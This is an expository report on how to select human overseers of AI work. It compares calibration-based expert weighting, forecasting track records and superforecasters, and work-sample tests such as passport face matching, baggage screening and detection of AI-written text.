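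Suppose Eve and Finn answer ten questions about percentages and make the same best guesses. Eve sets her low and high figures 10 points either side of each guess, and Finn sets his 20 points either side. The information scores below are for a best guess of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
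| Eve | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 0.5% |
| Finn | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 99.5% |

Eve's ranges are half as wide, but six of the ten true values fell outside them, so she loses nearly all her weight even without a cutoff. Her extra precision could not make up for the misses, because information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by factors of thousands.

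Finn's 0.83 is the highest score anyone can get on ten questions. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, treat any score above about 0.05 as good calibration and warn against reading much into differences between good scores. In one of their examples, an expert scores 0.39 instead of 0.83 only because four best guesses were exactly right, which put those true values in the "wrong" interval.

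In 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, only 87 of 320 experts scored above 0.05 for calibration, and about a third scored below 0.0001. One study asked nine specialists what invasive species had cost the Great Lakes. The specialist who gave the narrowest ranges had the worst calibration score, about two in a billion. The model gave all the weight to two of the nine, and their combined forecast scored 0.93 for calibration, compared with 0.04 for a forecast that weighted all nine equally.

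### Performance weights against equal weights

The Great Lakes comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the analysts used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. A fair test needs new questions, but the quantities that panels estimate usually stay unknown. Researchers therefore set the weights with some of the seed questions and test the weighted forecast on the rest.

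Robert Clemen raised this problem in 2008, in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*. He removed one seed question at a time, calculated the weights from the others and tested the resulting forecast on the removed question. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, objected that removing a question favours the experts who got it wrong. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, illustrate this with a coin. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another puts it at 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is a sensible 50%. But if the analyst removes one tail to use as a test, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast for heads rises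 to 68%, which leaves only 32% for the tail being tested. Removing a head likewise leaves only 32% for heads, so performance weighting gives the tested outcome too low a probability in both cases.

Cooke instead split the seed questions of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Later analyses set the weights with about 80% of the questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, averaging over every possible split. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the collection to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42 of the studies. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both analyses, but the data are public, and a result this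 lopsided is very unlikely to be chance.

On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted forecasts won because they were much more informative than the equally weighted ones, by a margin that corresponds to ranges roughly half as wide. They were slightly worse calibrated, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54. Averaging everyone's distributions produces a cautious forecast that is seldom badly wrong but may be too vague to act on. Testing lets the analyst keep the experts whose narrower ranges can be trusted.

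Performance weights also improved best guesses, though by less. Cooke and colleagues report that averaging the experts' best guesses gave a typical error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted forecast and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted one. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and combining them properly. Performance weighting reduced the error by only about another tenth, and in this comparison the analysts set the weights using the same questions they used to measure the error.

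Clemen's doubts left open whether the experts really differed or some were just lucky. To find out, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel to create artificial experts, a thousand times per study. If only luck separated the real experts, their average calibration should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Experts therefore differ in calibration far more clearly than people differ in catching lies. But the shuffling doesn't show whether they differ in knowledge or only in habit, because someone who always gives narrow ranges will do badly on question after question, just as a credulous person keeps believing liars.

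A short test also doesn't reliably identify the single best expert. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. The researchers then repeated the weighting with every possible set of three questions left out. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of them received anywhere from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which questions were left out.

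### Averaging a few good judges

An employer who can't be sure which judge is best can average the answers of several who did well. In *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick studied this approach. The organiser ranks the judges by some evidence of ability, such as their accuracy on earlier questions, and takes an unweighted average of the top five judges' answers. In simulations and in 90 existing data sets, this gave accurate answers under a wide range of conditions.

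*The Psychology of Second Guesses* (2016) summarises decades of research in which the average of several guesses typically beat one person's guess, even when that person had a very good track record. One reason is that different people's errors partly cancel. Another is that the top scorer on a test probably owes some of the lead to luck, which matters less when five people's guesses are averaged.

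A whole crowd's average answer can be less accurate than that of its best few members when the weaker members share a mistake. Suppose the best of 50 judges typically errs by 8 points, the next four by 10 and the other 45 by 20. If all the errors are independent, the average of the top five typically errs by about 4 points and the average of all 50 by less than 3, so the whole crowd is more accurate. But if the 45 weaker judges also share a misconception that pushes their answers 10 points too high, the whole crowd's typical error rises to about 9 points. That is worse than the best judge alone, while the top five are unaffected. People who check AI work might, for example, share a misplaced trust in fluent explanations.

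The classical model often goes further than this and relies on one person. In 15 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, the usual cutoff gave a single expert all the weight. In the larger collection, performance weights had their biggest advantage when this happened, apparently because the best expert was unusually good. The two results are easier to reconcile given what each group was averaging. Adding a second expert's distribution tends to widen a forecast when the experts disagree, but averaging best guesses lets errors cancel without that drawback. A panel voting on whether an AI's answer is correct is closer to averaging best guesses, so an employer would usually do better with several good judges than with one.

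### What a calibration test misses

Calibration is different from knowledge, as with Cara, the invented judge who gave every claim a 50% chance of being true. Cooke's reply to Clemen contains a subtler example. Two forecasters each give a chance of rain for 1,000 days, using each of ten levels, from 5% to 95%, on 100 days. The first is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on 5 of the days given 5%, 15 of the days given 15%, and so on. For the second, it never rains on days given less than 50% and always rains on days given more.

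The second forecaster is badly calibrated but gets the better Brier score (0.08 against 0.17). Cooke used the example to argue against scores of this kind, because the classical model is meant to produce probabilities that people can take at face value. Someone choosing an overseer should instead favor such scores, because the second forecaster tells wet days from dry ones without error, and an employer could correct the stated figures, as with Dev's.

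Eve knew exactly as much as Finn, and doubling the width of her ranges would make her answers identical to his. The classical model never adjusts an expert's answers, so it would discard what she knows. The UK AI Security Institute's idea of giving less weight to less calibrated raters could also discard knowledge, unless researchers first try correcting the raters' stated confidence.

Candidates can also improve their scores by hedging. Suppose Gus makes the same best guesses as Eve and Finn but sets his low and high figures 40 points either side. All ten true values fall inside his ranges, five on each side of the best guess. With 90% coverage he should expect about nine, but ten questions are too few to show the difference clearly, so his calibration score is still 0.55. His information score is only 0.04, but the product of the two scores is about ten times Eve's. Clemen asked whether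 the method gives experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly on each question. Colson and Cooke answer that honesty maximises the expected score over a large set of questions, but this doesn't guarantee that it does so on a test of ten. The Brier score rewards honesty on every question, provided that candidates want the best expected score rather than just the best chance of coming first.

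Calibration changes with the difficulty of the questions. In 1977 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people were most overconfident on hard questions and could be underconfident on easy ones. A judge who says "80% sure" about everything is perfectly calibrated on a test where 80% of the answers are right. If the job is harder and the judge still says "80% sure" but is right only 60% of the time, the judge is overconfident by 20 percentage points. An overseer who was well calibrated on last year's AI outputs may therefore be overconfident about this year's if the errors have become harder to see.

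A good score in one field may not predict good judgment in another. Colson and Cooke advise against testing experts with general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because earlier research found that experts did no better on them than other people and that the answers did not predict performance in the expert's own field. Even within a field, the form of the question may matter. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were good at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how two quantities were related. They add that researchers don't yet know how well experts can extend their knowledge to neighbouring subjects.

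The classical model is also limited in what it can show about overseers, because nearly all its applications concern quantities, while an overseer usually decides whether something is correct. Cooke proposed a version for questions with a few fixed answers, but analysts have rarely used it, and according to Hanea and Nane it needs many more seed questions.

### Knowing when to ask for help

Calibration is most useful in practice when an overseer can pass a difficult case to someone else. Suppose a wrong verdict costs $1,000, and a specialist who is always right charges $100 per case. The overseer should ask the specialist whenever the chance of being wrong is above 10%, which means whenever confidence is below 90%. Three overseers each review 100 AI outputs, and each would judge 80 correctly without the specialist.

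| Stated confidence | Cases passed on | Errors left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% every time | 0 | 20 | $20,000 |
| 80% every time | 100 | 0 | $10,000 |
| 96% on half, 64% on half (both accurate) | 50 | 2 | $7,000 |

All three overseers are equally accurate, but the overconfident one costs nearly three times as much as the one who knows which cases are hard. The overseer who says 80% every time is calibrated and avoids the expensive mistakes, but only by sending every case to the specialist, so the employer could have hired just the specialist.

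A fourth overseer might separate the easy cases from the hard ones equally well but report 99% confidence on the easy ones and 92% on the hard ones. Under the 90% rule, this person would never ask for help, and the cost would be $20,000. If a test revealed this habit, the employer could raise the threshold to 95% and cut the cost to $7,000. An employer hiring for this work should therefore look first for people who are less sure when they are wrong, and then use test results to set each person's threshold.

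The rule fails if an AI system's mistakes also make the overseer confident, as happened in the *Confirmation bias* experiments when people researched a model's wrong answers. No confidence threshold can catch an error that the overseer feels certain about, so the employer also needs to send the specialist a random sample of confident approvals.

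## How well does a track record predict later accuracy?

In the 1980s Philip Tetlock, whose later work inspired the idea of superjudges, noticed that highly regarded analysts of world politics often disagreed about how the cold war was going and what would happen next. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that this disagreement made it unclear what "expert" meant.

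Tetlock scored 82,000 predictions that 284 pundits made for his study between 1983 and 2003, according to Quillette's *Inside the Superforecasters* (2015). The pundits estimated the chances of events up to five years away, such as a peaceful end to apartheid in South Africa or a coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Many struggled to beat simple statistical models, or even chance. Those who drew on many small ideas, whom Tetlock called "foxes", were less overconfident than the "hedgehogs", who relied on one big theory.

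These results counted against credentials, but an employer also needs to know whether someone who forecasts well one year will do so again the next.

### Picking the superforecasters

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, began a tournament in which university groups forecast the same world events, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by April 2012. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning group, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the project's forecasts were 25% to 30% better than those of a prediction market for professional analysts with access to classified information. But the project combined many people's forecasts and gave the best forecasters more weight, so this doesn't show that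 a typical volunteer could beat a typical analyst.

The project used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, on which someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. After the first year, it used these scores to pick the five best forecasters from each of its twelve experimental groups, roughly the top 2%. It called these 60 people superforecasters and put them into five elite teams (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*).

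About 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts, which cites Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's performance and the next was 0.65.

A correlation of 0.65 is strong, but not strong enough to explain why so many kept their status. If scores in both years follow normal curves, only about 27% of the top 2% would finish in the top 2% again. The group's average score would regress from 2.4 standard deviations above the mean to about 1.6. Mellers and colleagues saw no sign of this. The project may have had a looser standard for keeping the status, and working in an elite team probably also made people more accurate.

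### Selection, training and teamwork

The project had randomly assigned its other forecasters to work alone or in teams, with or without training, so differences between those groups show the effects of training and teamwork. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to look at how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. The scores below, where lower is better, are for the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

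| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, trained teams beat untrained individuals by 0.11, and superforecasters beat trained teams by 0.09. Ordinary training and teamwork therefore helped about as much as the superforecaster programme did on top of them. In the first week, the superforecasters' lead over trained teams was larger, at 0.15.

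It is unclear how much of that advantage came from picking the right people, because the project put all 60 into elite teams and left no equally good forecasters in ordinary teams for comparison. The superforecasters also worked much harder. They made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, and answered 95 questions, compared with 61. This extra effort can't fully explain their lead in the first week, when there had been little time to revise predictions. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

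An employer who copies only how superforecasters were selected should therefore expect a smaller improvement than their results suggest. To find out how much smaller, the employer could leave a random half of the top scorers in their old teams.

### What went with accuracy

In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 of the project's forecasters, who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. They left out the superforecasters, although including them did not change the results. The correlations below have the opposite sign from those in the paper, so a positive correlation means greater accuracy.

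| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Predictions made per question | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Intelligence (several tests combined) | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge (two quizzes combined) | 0.22 |
| Training | 0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

Intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness together had a multiple correlation of 0.31 with accuracy. How people worked predicted accuracy better, with a multiple correlation of 0.54 for the number of predictions per question and the time spent on them. All the measures together reached 0.64.

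The correlations between traits and accuracy would probably be higher in a more varied group. Everyone needed a bachelor's degree to enter, and almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training. At least 86% of people got each of the three numeracy questions right, so the low correlation for numeracy (0.09) means little. Intelligence mattered less as the tournament went on. One intelligence test correlated 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions but only 0.10 on the last 50, perhaps because practice made up for some of the difference in intelligence.

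The high correlation for repeated predictions also needs careful interpretation, because people can score better by returning to a question as it gets easier. Whether a president will still be in office on 31 January, for example, gets easier to predict as January passes. When the researchers counted only each person's first forecast, the benefit of updating disappeared. An overseer who gives a single verdict on an AI's answer has no chance to update it, although one who supervises a long project may have to revise an early approval when new evidence comes in.

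People's accuracy was very consistent from question to question. Coefficient alpha was 0.88, and a typical participant answered 121 questions. Adjusted for test length, that corresponds to a reliability of about 0.49 for 16 questions. Reliability on lie-detection tests of about 16 questions was 0.13.

Differences between forecasters also showed up early. After the first 25 questions had closed, when people had answered about 15 of them on average, Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. Over the remaining questions, the two groups' standardised scores differed by an average of 0.54, which is large compared with the standard deviation of individuals' average scores, 0.29. This gap implies a correlation of a little under 0.6 between early and later scores.

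Some of this consistency came from people's working conditions. Those who started in a team mostly stayed in one, and teamwork and training together accounted for about 12% of the differences in accuracy. Someone hired for a good record earned in a strong team may therefore be less accurate without that team.

### Tests and track records compared in the same people

IARPA's next tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, allowed a direct comparison between tests and track records. In 2018 it randomly assigned volunteers to research groups. One group, SAGE, gave its volunteers four tests of numerical and abstract reasoning, two questionnaires about thinking style, and a quiz on world politics. It then studied the 326 volunteers who made at least five forecasts on the tournament's 188 questions.

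The tests, together with age, gender and education, explained 14% of the differences in accuracy between people. To see what a track record would add, SAGE sorted the questions by when their answers became known. It scored people on the first 10 questions, then the first 20, and so on up to 80, and used each score to help predict their accuracy on the last 108.

SAGE scored track records in three ways. The simplest averaged a person's accuracy relative to others on the same questions. The second adjusted that average for how long before the outcome each forecast was made, since late forecasts are easier. The third, item response scoring, made the same adjustment and gave more weight to questions that separated good forecasters from bad ones.

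SAGE repeated the study in 2019 with 547 paid online workers, 398 questions and a shorter set of tests. The table shows what share of the differences between people each model explained.

| Information in the model | 2018, after 80 questions | 2019, after 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and demographics only | 14% | 11% |
| With record added, simple averages | 34% | 41% |
| With record added, averages adjusted for timing | 41% | 48% |
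| With record added, item response scores | 57% | 53% |

By the selection-gain formula, hiring the top 20% on tests and demographics in 2018 would raise average skill by about 0.5 standard deviations. Adding the track record would raise the gain to about 0.8 with simple averages or 1.1 with item response scores. These gains are probably somewhat too high, because models usually fit the data used to build them better than new data. When SAGE tested its models on later questions, item response scores did about as well as averages adjusted for timing, and both did better than simple averages. An employer could therefore use the adjusted averages, which are much easier to compute.

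In both seasons, past performance was the most useful kind of information once only 20 questions had been resolved. But in 2018 "past performance" included how many forecasts people had made, and until 40 questions had been resolved, this number predicted their later accuracy better than their earlier accuracy did. The average volunteer answered only 14 of the 188 questions, so an early record contained few scored answers and mostly reflected how keen the volunteer was.

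The 2019 season is better evidence for accuracy itself, because workers had to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session to get paid and so differed less in effort. Past accuracy was the best predictor from SAGE's first measurement, after 20 questions. But the predictions improved more slowly than in 2018. After 80 questions, the model with item response scores explained 35% of the differences, compared with 57% the year before.

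A good record was less valuable when SAGE combined everyone's forecasts, because averaging had already cancelled many individual errors. Giving more weight to people with better records or test scores improved the combined forecast slightly, and the choice of scoring method hardly mattered. A good record therefore matters most where one person's verdict decides the outcome.

### People without a record

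New overseers have no record, and building one can be slow. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, recommend the superforecaster method to organisers with enough resources. They would start with thousands of people, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. Few employers could recruit that many people or wait that long. They roughly rank the evidence, with accuracy-based measures first, behaviour such as frequent updating in the middle, and psychological tests and signs of expertise last.

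SAGE's results suggest starting with short tests of numerical reasoning and relying more on the track record as it grows. The 2019 set of tests had only 36 questions, about a third as many as in 2018, but predicted accuracy nearly as well.

Education was among the strongest predictors for newcomers in 2018, which is a point in favour of credentials. It predicted little in 2019, but only 11% of that year's paid workers had a bachelor's degree, so education varied too little among them to predict much, whereas the 2018 volunteers were a more mixed group. These results fit the earlier finding that credentials are better at sorting people from different backgrounds than at ranking people with similar ones.

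SAGE also asked people how confident they were in their quiz answers, an idea based on Cooke's seed questions. Overconfidence on the quiz did not consistently predict forecasting accuracy. This was a poor test of the idea, because the quiz's reliability was 0.44 in 2018 and zero in 2019.

The traits that predict accuracy differ from study to study. *Predicting progress* describes a three-year contest in which 520 people forecast trends such as armed conflict and carbon dioxide levels. Intellectual humility (recognising the limits of one's own knowledge) consistently predicted accuracy, while intelligence had little predictive power. In Hubeny and colleagues' studies of false claims, self-rated humility predicted almost nothing. Employers who choose newcomers by their traits should therefore check their choices against the newcomers' actual verdicts as soon as they have some.

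### Forecasts of AI progress

All these tournaments tested people on the same kinds of questions that had earned them their records. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked forecasters about less familiar subjects, including AI. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They spent four months forecasting risks to humanity and related trends, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that helped others forecast accurately.

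By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities the two groups had given to the AI outcomes that occurred. The first three rows concern scores on standard tests of AI models.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
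| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. On climate technology, they were closer to the truth than the experts. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters also gave lower forecasts than the experts for how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, though both groups' forecasts were far too high.

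The superforecasters may have expected less change in both fields, which helped them where progress was slow and hurt them where it was fast. The two groups were almost equally accurate over all the resolved questions, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

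Four AI outcomes are also too few to show that experts forecast AI better in general, especially since all four reflect the same surprise about how fast models improved. But people with strong records in forecasting world politics still made a large error about AI. An overseer's record with older AI systems might be similarly misleading if the next system fails in new ways.

The organisers hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose views on long-term risks to trust. In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says that superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and experts put it at 6%. But the correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk was close to zero. This test was weak because the groups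 differed so little in accuracy, but so far the record gives no reason to prefer either estimate.

### AI forecasters against people

By late 2026, AI systems were forecasting about as well as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. That difference could easily be due to chance, whereas the professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals in the 2026 contest still outscored every individual bot. Selection mattered for the bots too, because a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12 points.

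In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its own benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's project, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024. The company has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness. The Metaculus contest avoids this problem because people and bots answered the same new questions.

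Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that these results cover traditional questions, such as who will win an election. We don't yet know whether AI does as well on other kinds, including conditional questions such as how a particular election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

A superforecaster's record is no longer evidence of an advantage over the AI systems he or she might oversee, at least in forecasting. It can still help an employer choose between people.

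### Does forecasting skill carry over to judging arguments?

There are some reasons to expect good forecasters to be good judges of arguments. Atanasov and Himmelstein say that accurate forecasters also tend to do well on other quantitative and logical problems. AI Impacts quotes Mellers as saying that superforecasters make fewer standard reasoning errors than other people.

But some habits that improve forecasts are of little use when checking an argument. Forecasters who had taken the project's training recorded which parts of it they used for each prediction. Their predictions were most accurate when they had compared the event with similar past cases. Those predictions had an average score of 0.17, compared with 0.26 for the next best technique (lower is better). Comparing cases works partly because it lets people set aside a persuasive story and start from how often such events happen.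 Knowing how often published proofs are wrong doesn't help a referee decide whether a particular step in a proof is valid.

Forecasting and debate judging also differ in where the information comes from. Forecasters choose what to read and can revise their forecasts for months, while a debate judge mainly sees what the two sides decide to present.

A follow-up to the 2022 tournament was more like the work of a judge. Karger describes how 22 people with very different views of AI risk each spent about 50 to 100 hours on the subject and one another's arguments. At the start, the worried group put the risk at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. Karger thought that by the end they largely understood each other, but their estimates had hardly moved closer together. The answer to even the most useful short-term question they could find would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the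 gap by 2030.

This doesn't show that either side judged badly, because nobody knows the right answer and one side may have been right not to change its view. The Good Judgment Project can't settle the matter either. Karger points out that it measured the accuracy of people's forecasts and did not study the quality of their explanations. A direct test would give people with long forecasting records, and others with similar education, the same mix of sound and flawed arguments to judge.

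## Do tests built from the task itself select better overseers?

A test made of samples of the work is closer to an overseer's job than forecasting is. Nobody has followed AI overseers from such a test into the job, but researchers have studied similar tests for people who check passports, screen luggage and spot AI-written text. In each case, people look for something easy to miss.

### Matching faces to passports

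*Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested staff at the Sydney Passport Office, who averaged more than eight years' experience. Students came to the officers' desks with ID cards. Each card brought up a photo of either that student or another student who looked similar, and the officer had ten seconds to decide whether the photo matched the person at the desk. The 30 officers wrongly accepted 14% of the fraudulent photos and rejected 6% of the valid ones, a group *d′* of about 2.6, compared with 0.24 in the lie-detection studies. But the task was easier than real passport checks, because the photos were only days old and the impostors came from a small, varied group of students.

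Experience did not seem to help. On a standard test of 40 pairs of faces, officers averaged 79% and the general population 81%. Across three tests, the correlations between years of service and accuracy were −0.24, 0.00 and −0.10. With 30 officers or fewer in each test, these results can't rule out a small benefit, but none of the correlations was positive. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* reports similar correlations (−0.25 and 0.00) for two groups of Australian passport staff who check possible matches found by software. White and colleagues point out that officers rarely learn whether their decisions were right.

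On a 40-pair test, some officers made no mistakes, while others scored below 70%. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points, but the actual one was 10, so true skill had a standard deviation of about 8 points and the test's reliability was about 0.6. By the selection-gain formula, choosing the top 20% of these officers would raise average accuracy from 79% to about 88%. Scores also correlated 0.43 with catching fraudulent photos at the desk. They did not predict who would accept valid photos, probably because nearly everyone did that well.

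Some police forces already choose people this way. London's Metropolitan Police recruits from its own ranks "super-recognisers", people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers* (Robertson, Noyes and colleagues, 2016) tested four of them and found that they matched faces far better than ordinary people. But a good laboratory score may not fully carry over to police work. Simulations in *Super-recognizers* (Ramon, Bobak and White, 2019) found that even ideal laboratory tests would bring only modest gains in accuracy.

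The Berlin police have a test made from real police images. Its wrong answers include faces that a recognition algorithm had mistaken for the target, so high scorers avoid some of the software's errors. Ramon and Vowels compared this test with three laboratory tests in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* (2026). The force invited nearly 18,000 officers, and 270 completed all the tests. The 68 who qualified as super-recognisers in the laboratory tests did better on all five parts of the police test, by 0.4 to 1.3 standard deviations. But the laboratory tests missed some officers who excelled on the police images. The study did not measure how well either kind of test predicts performance on the job. Ramon also helped to develop the police test.

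### Faces that AI has made

In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave people a different task, judging whether each face in a series was real or AI-generated. Some participants first had about five minutes of training, which showed them typical flaws in AI-generated faces, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and gave them feedback on practice faces. The table shows the average *d′* for the four separate groups.

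| Group | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Ordinary participants | −0.49 | −0.07 |

A negative *d′* means that people called AI faces real more often than they called real faces real. Selection alone and training alone each raised performance roughly to chance. Together they raised accuracy to about 64%, which is still poor. Super-recognisers in an earlier study beat chance without training, but on faces from an older generator.

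Ordinary people may do worse than chance at spotting AI faces because they misread a valid clue. *Too good to be true* reports that AI faces look more average than real ones. Super-recognisers were more likely to judge the most average-looking faces as artificial, but other participants were not. Super-recognisers were 7 percentage points more accurate than a motivated comparison group.

In Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025), *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, people saw 75 pairs of faces for about 1.5 seconds each and picked the real one. A hundred of them repeated the test a week later, and their two scores correlated 0.70. Memory may have helped a little because the pairs were the same, although nobody had told them the answers. Scores correlated only about 0.2 with tests of face recognition and object recognition, and −0.03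 with experience of AI. A direct test of the task therefore predicted later scores much better than tests of general visual ability predicted performance on it. After correcting for measurement error, Chow and colleagues concluded that object recognition mattered more than face recognition, whereas *Too good to be true* gives face recognition a larger role. The two abilities are hard to separate because they are closely related.

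### Screening bags at the airport

*Increased Detection Performance in Airport Security Screening* (Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger, 2006) evaluated a test for choosing airport screeners, who look for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. The test shows applicants 256 black-and-white images for four seconds each, and half of the images contain a gun or a knife. Applicants already know what guns and knives look like, so the test mainly measures whether they can recognise one that is rotated, partly covered or in a crowded bag. Its reliability was about 0.9 or higher.

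Airports measure detection on the job with software that occasionally inserts a fictional weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag. The researchers collected 17 months of these results for 86 screeners, counting both hits and false alarms. Scores on the selection test correlated 0.41 with performance at work (95% confidence interval about 0.22 to 0.57). If the same correlation held for applicants, hiring the top 20% would raise performance by 0.57 standard deviations, about as much as a structured interview does in ordinary hiring.

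But these 86 people were probably hired without the test, because those hired with it had worked for only about a year. The correlation therefore shows that the test measures something useful in working screeners, but it doesn't show that the test predicts how applicants will later perform.

A second comparison did involve people hired with the test. After about a year at work, 101 of them scored higher than 453 screeners hired without it on another X-ray test, which covered many kinds of prohibited item. The hiring method accounted for about 28% of the variation in scores, but only 7% after the researchers adjusted for age and experience. The people hired with the test were 14 years younger on average, and 70% were men, compared with 31% of the others. The adjustment left out sex and is uncertain because the groups did not overlap in experience, so this comparison is weaker evidence than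 the workplace correlation.

### Spotting text written by AI

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to judge whether articles were written by a person or an AI model. Each round had 30 articles from American newspapers and magazines and 30 AI-written articles with the same titles. Four freelancers who did not use language models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, so they did little better than guessing. They still rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average. Five who often used the models for writing caught 93% of the AI articles, wrongly flagged 4% of the human ones and rated their confidence at 4.4.

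Over five rounds, the majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong about only one of 300 articles. The first 60 articles were also used to select those users, so the fair figure is one error in 240.

The five people eventually chosen had all passed a difficult test, although the paper's title suggests that frequent use of ChatGPT makes people good at detecting AI-written text. In a pilot study with five people, the only one who did well edited AI-written text every day. The researchers then recruited ten more people who often used language models, had edited AI text and had a professional background in writing or editing. Each took a screening test of five articles, each of which at most two people in the pilot had judged correctly. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to judge the rest of the 60 articles, where the pass mark was 90%. Four of them passed and joined the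 high scorer from the pilot.

So six of the ten people with the right background failed. Occupation didn't separate good judges from bad ones either. The five successful judges were three editors or proofreaders, a content writer and a language teacher. The four poor ones included a writer, someone who worked as a tutor, copywriter and author, and a person in finance who used AI every day. Experience of editing AI text probably made it easier to find good judges, but the test was still necessary. It isn't clear how much the experience contributed, because there were so few people and no large group of light users took the same test.

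The successful judges had learned to recognize habits of particular AI models. For example, about two-thirds of the unaltered articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contained the name Emily or Sarah. The poor judges treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and wrongly expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than AI.

When the researchers switched to a newer model, o1-pro, four of the five still did well. The fifth, a copy-editor, had caught 87% to 100% of AI articles in the first three rounds but only 17% of o1-pro's. In the last round, the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the clues the judges had described, and the copy-editor caught none. The copy-editor had treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, but o1-pro used them too. The majority vote hid this failure because the other four were still accurate.

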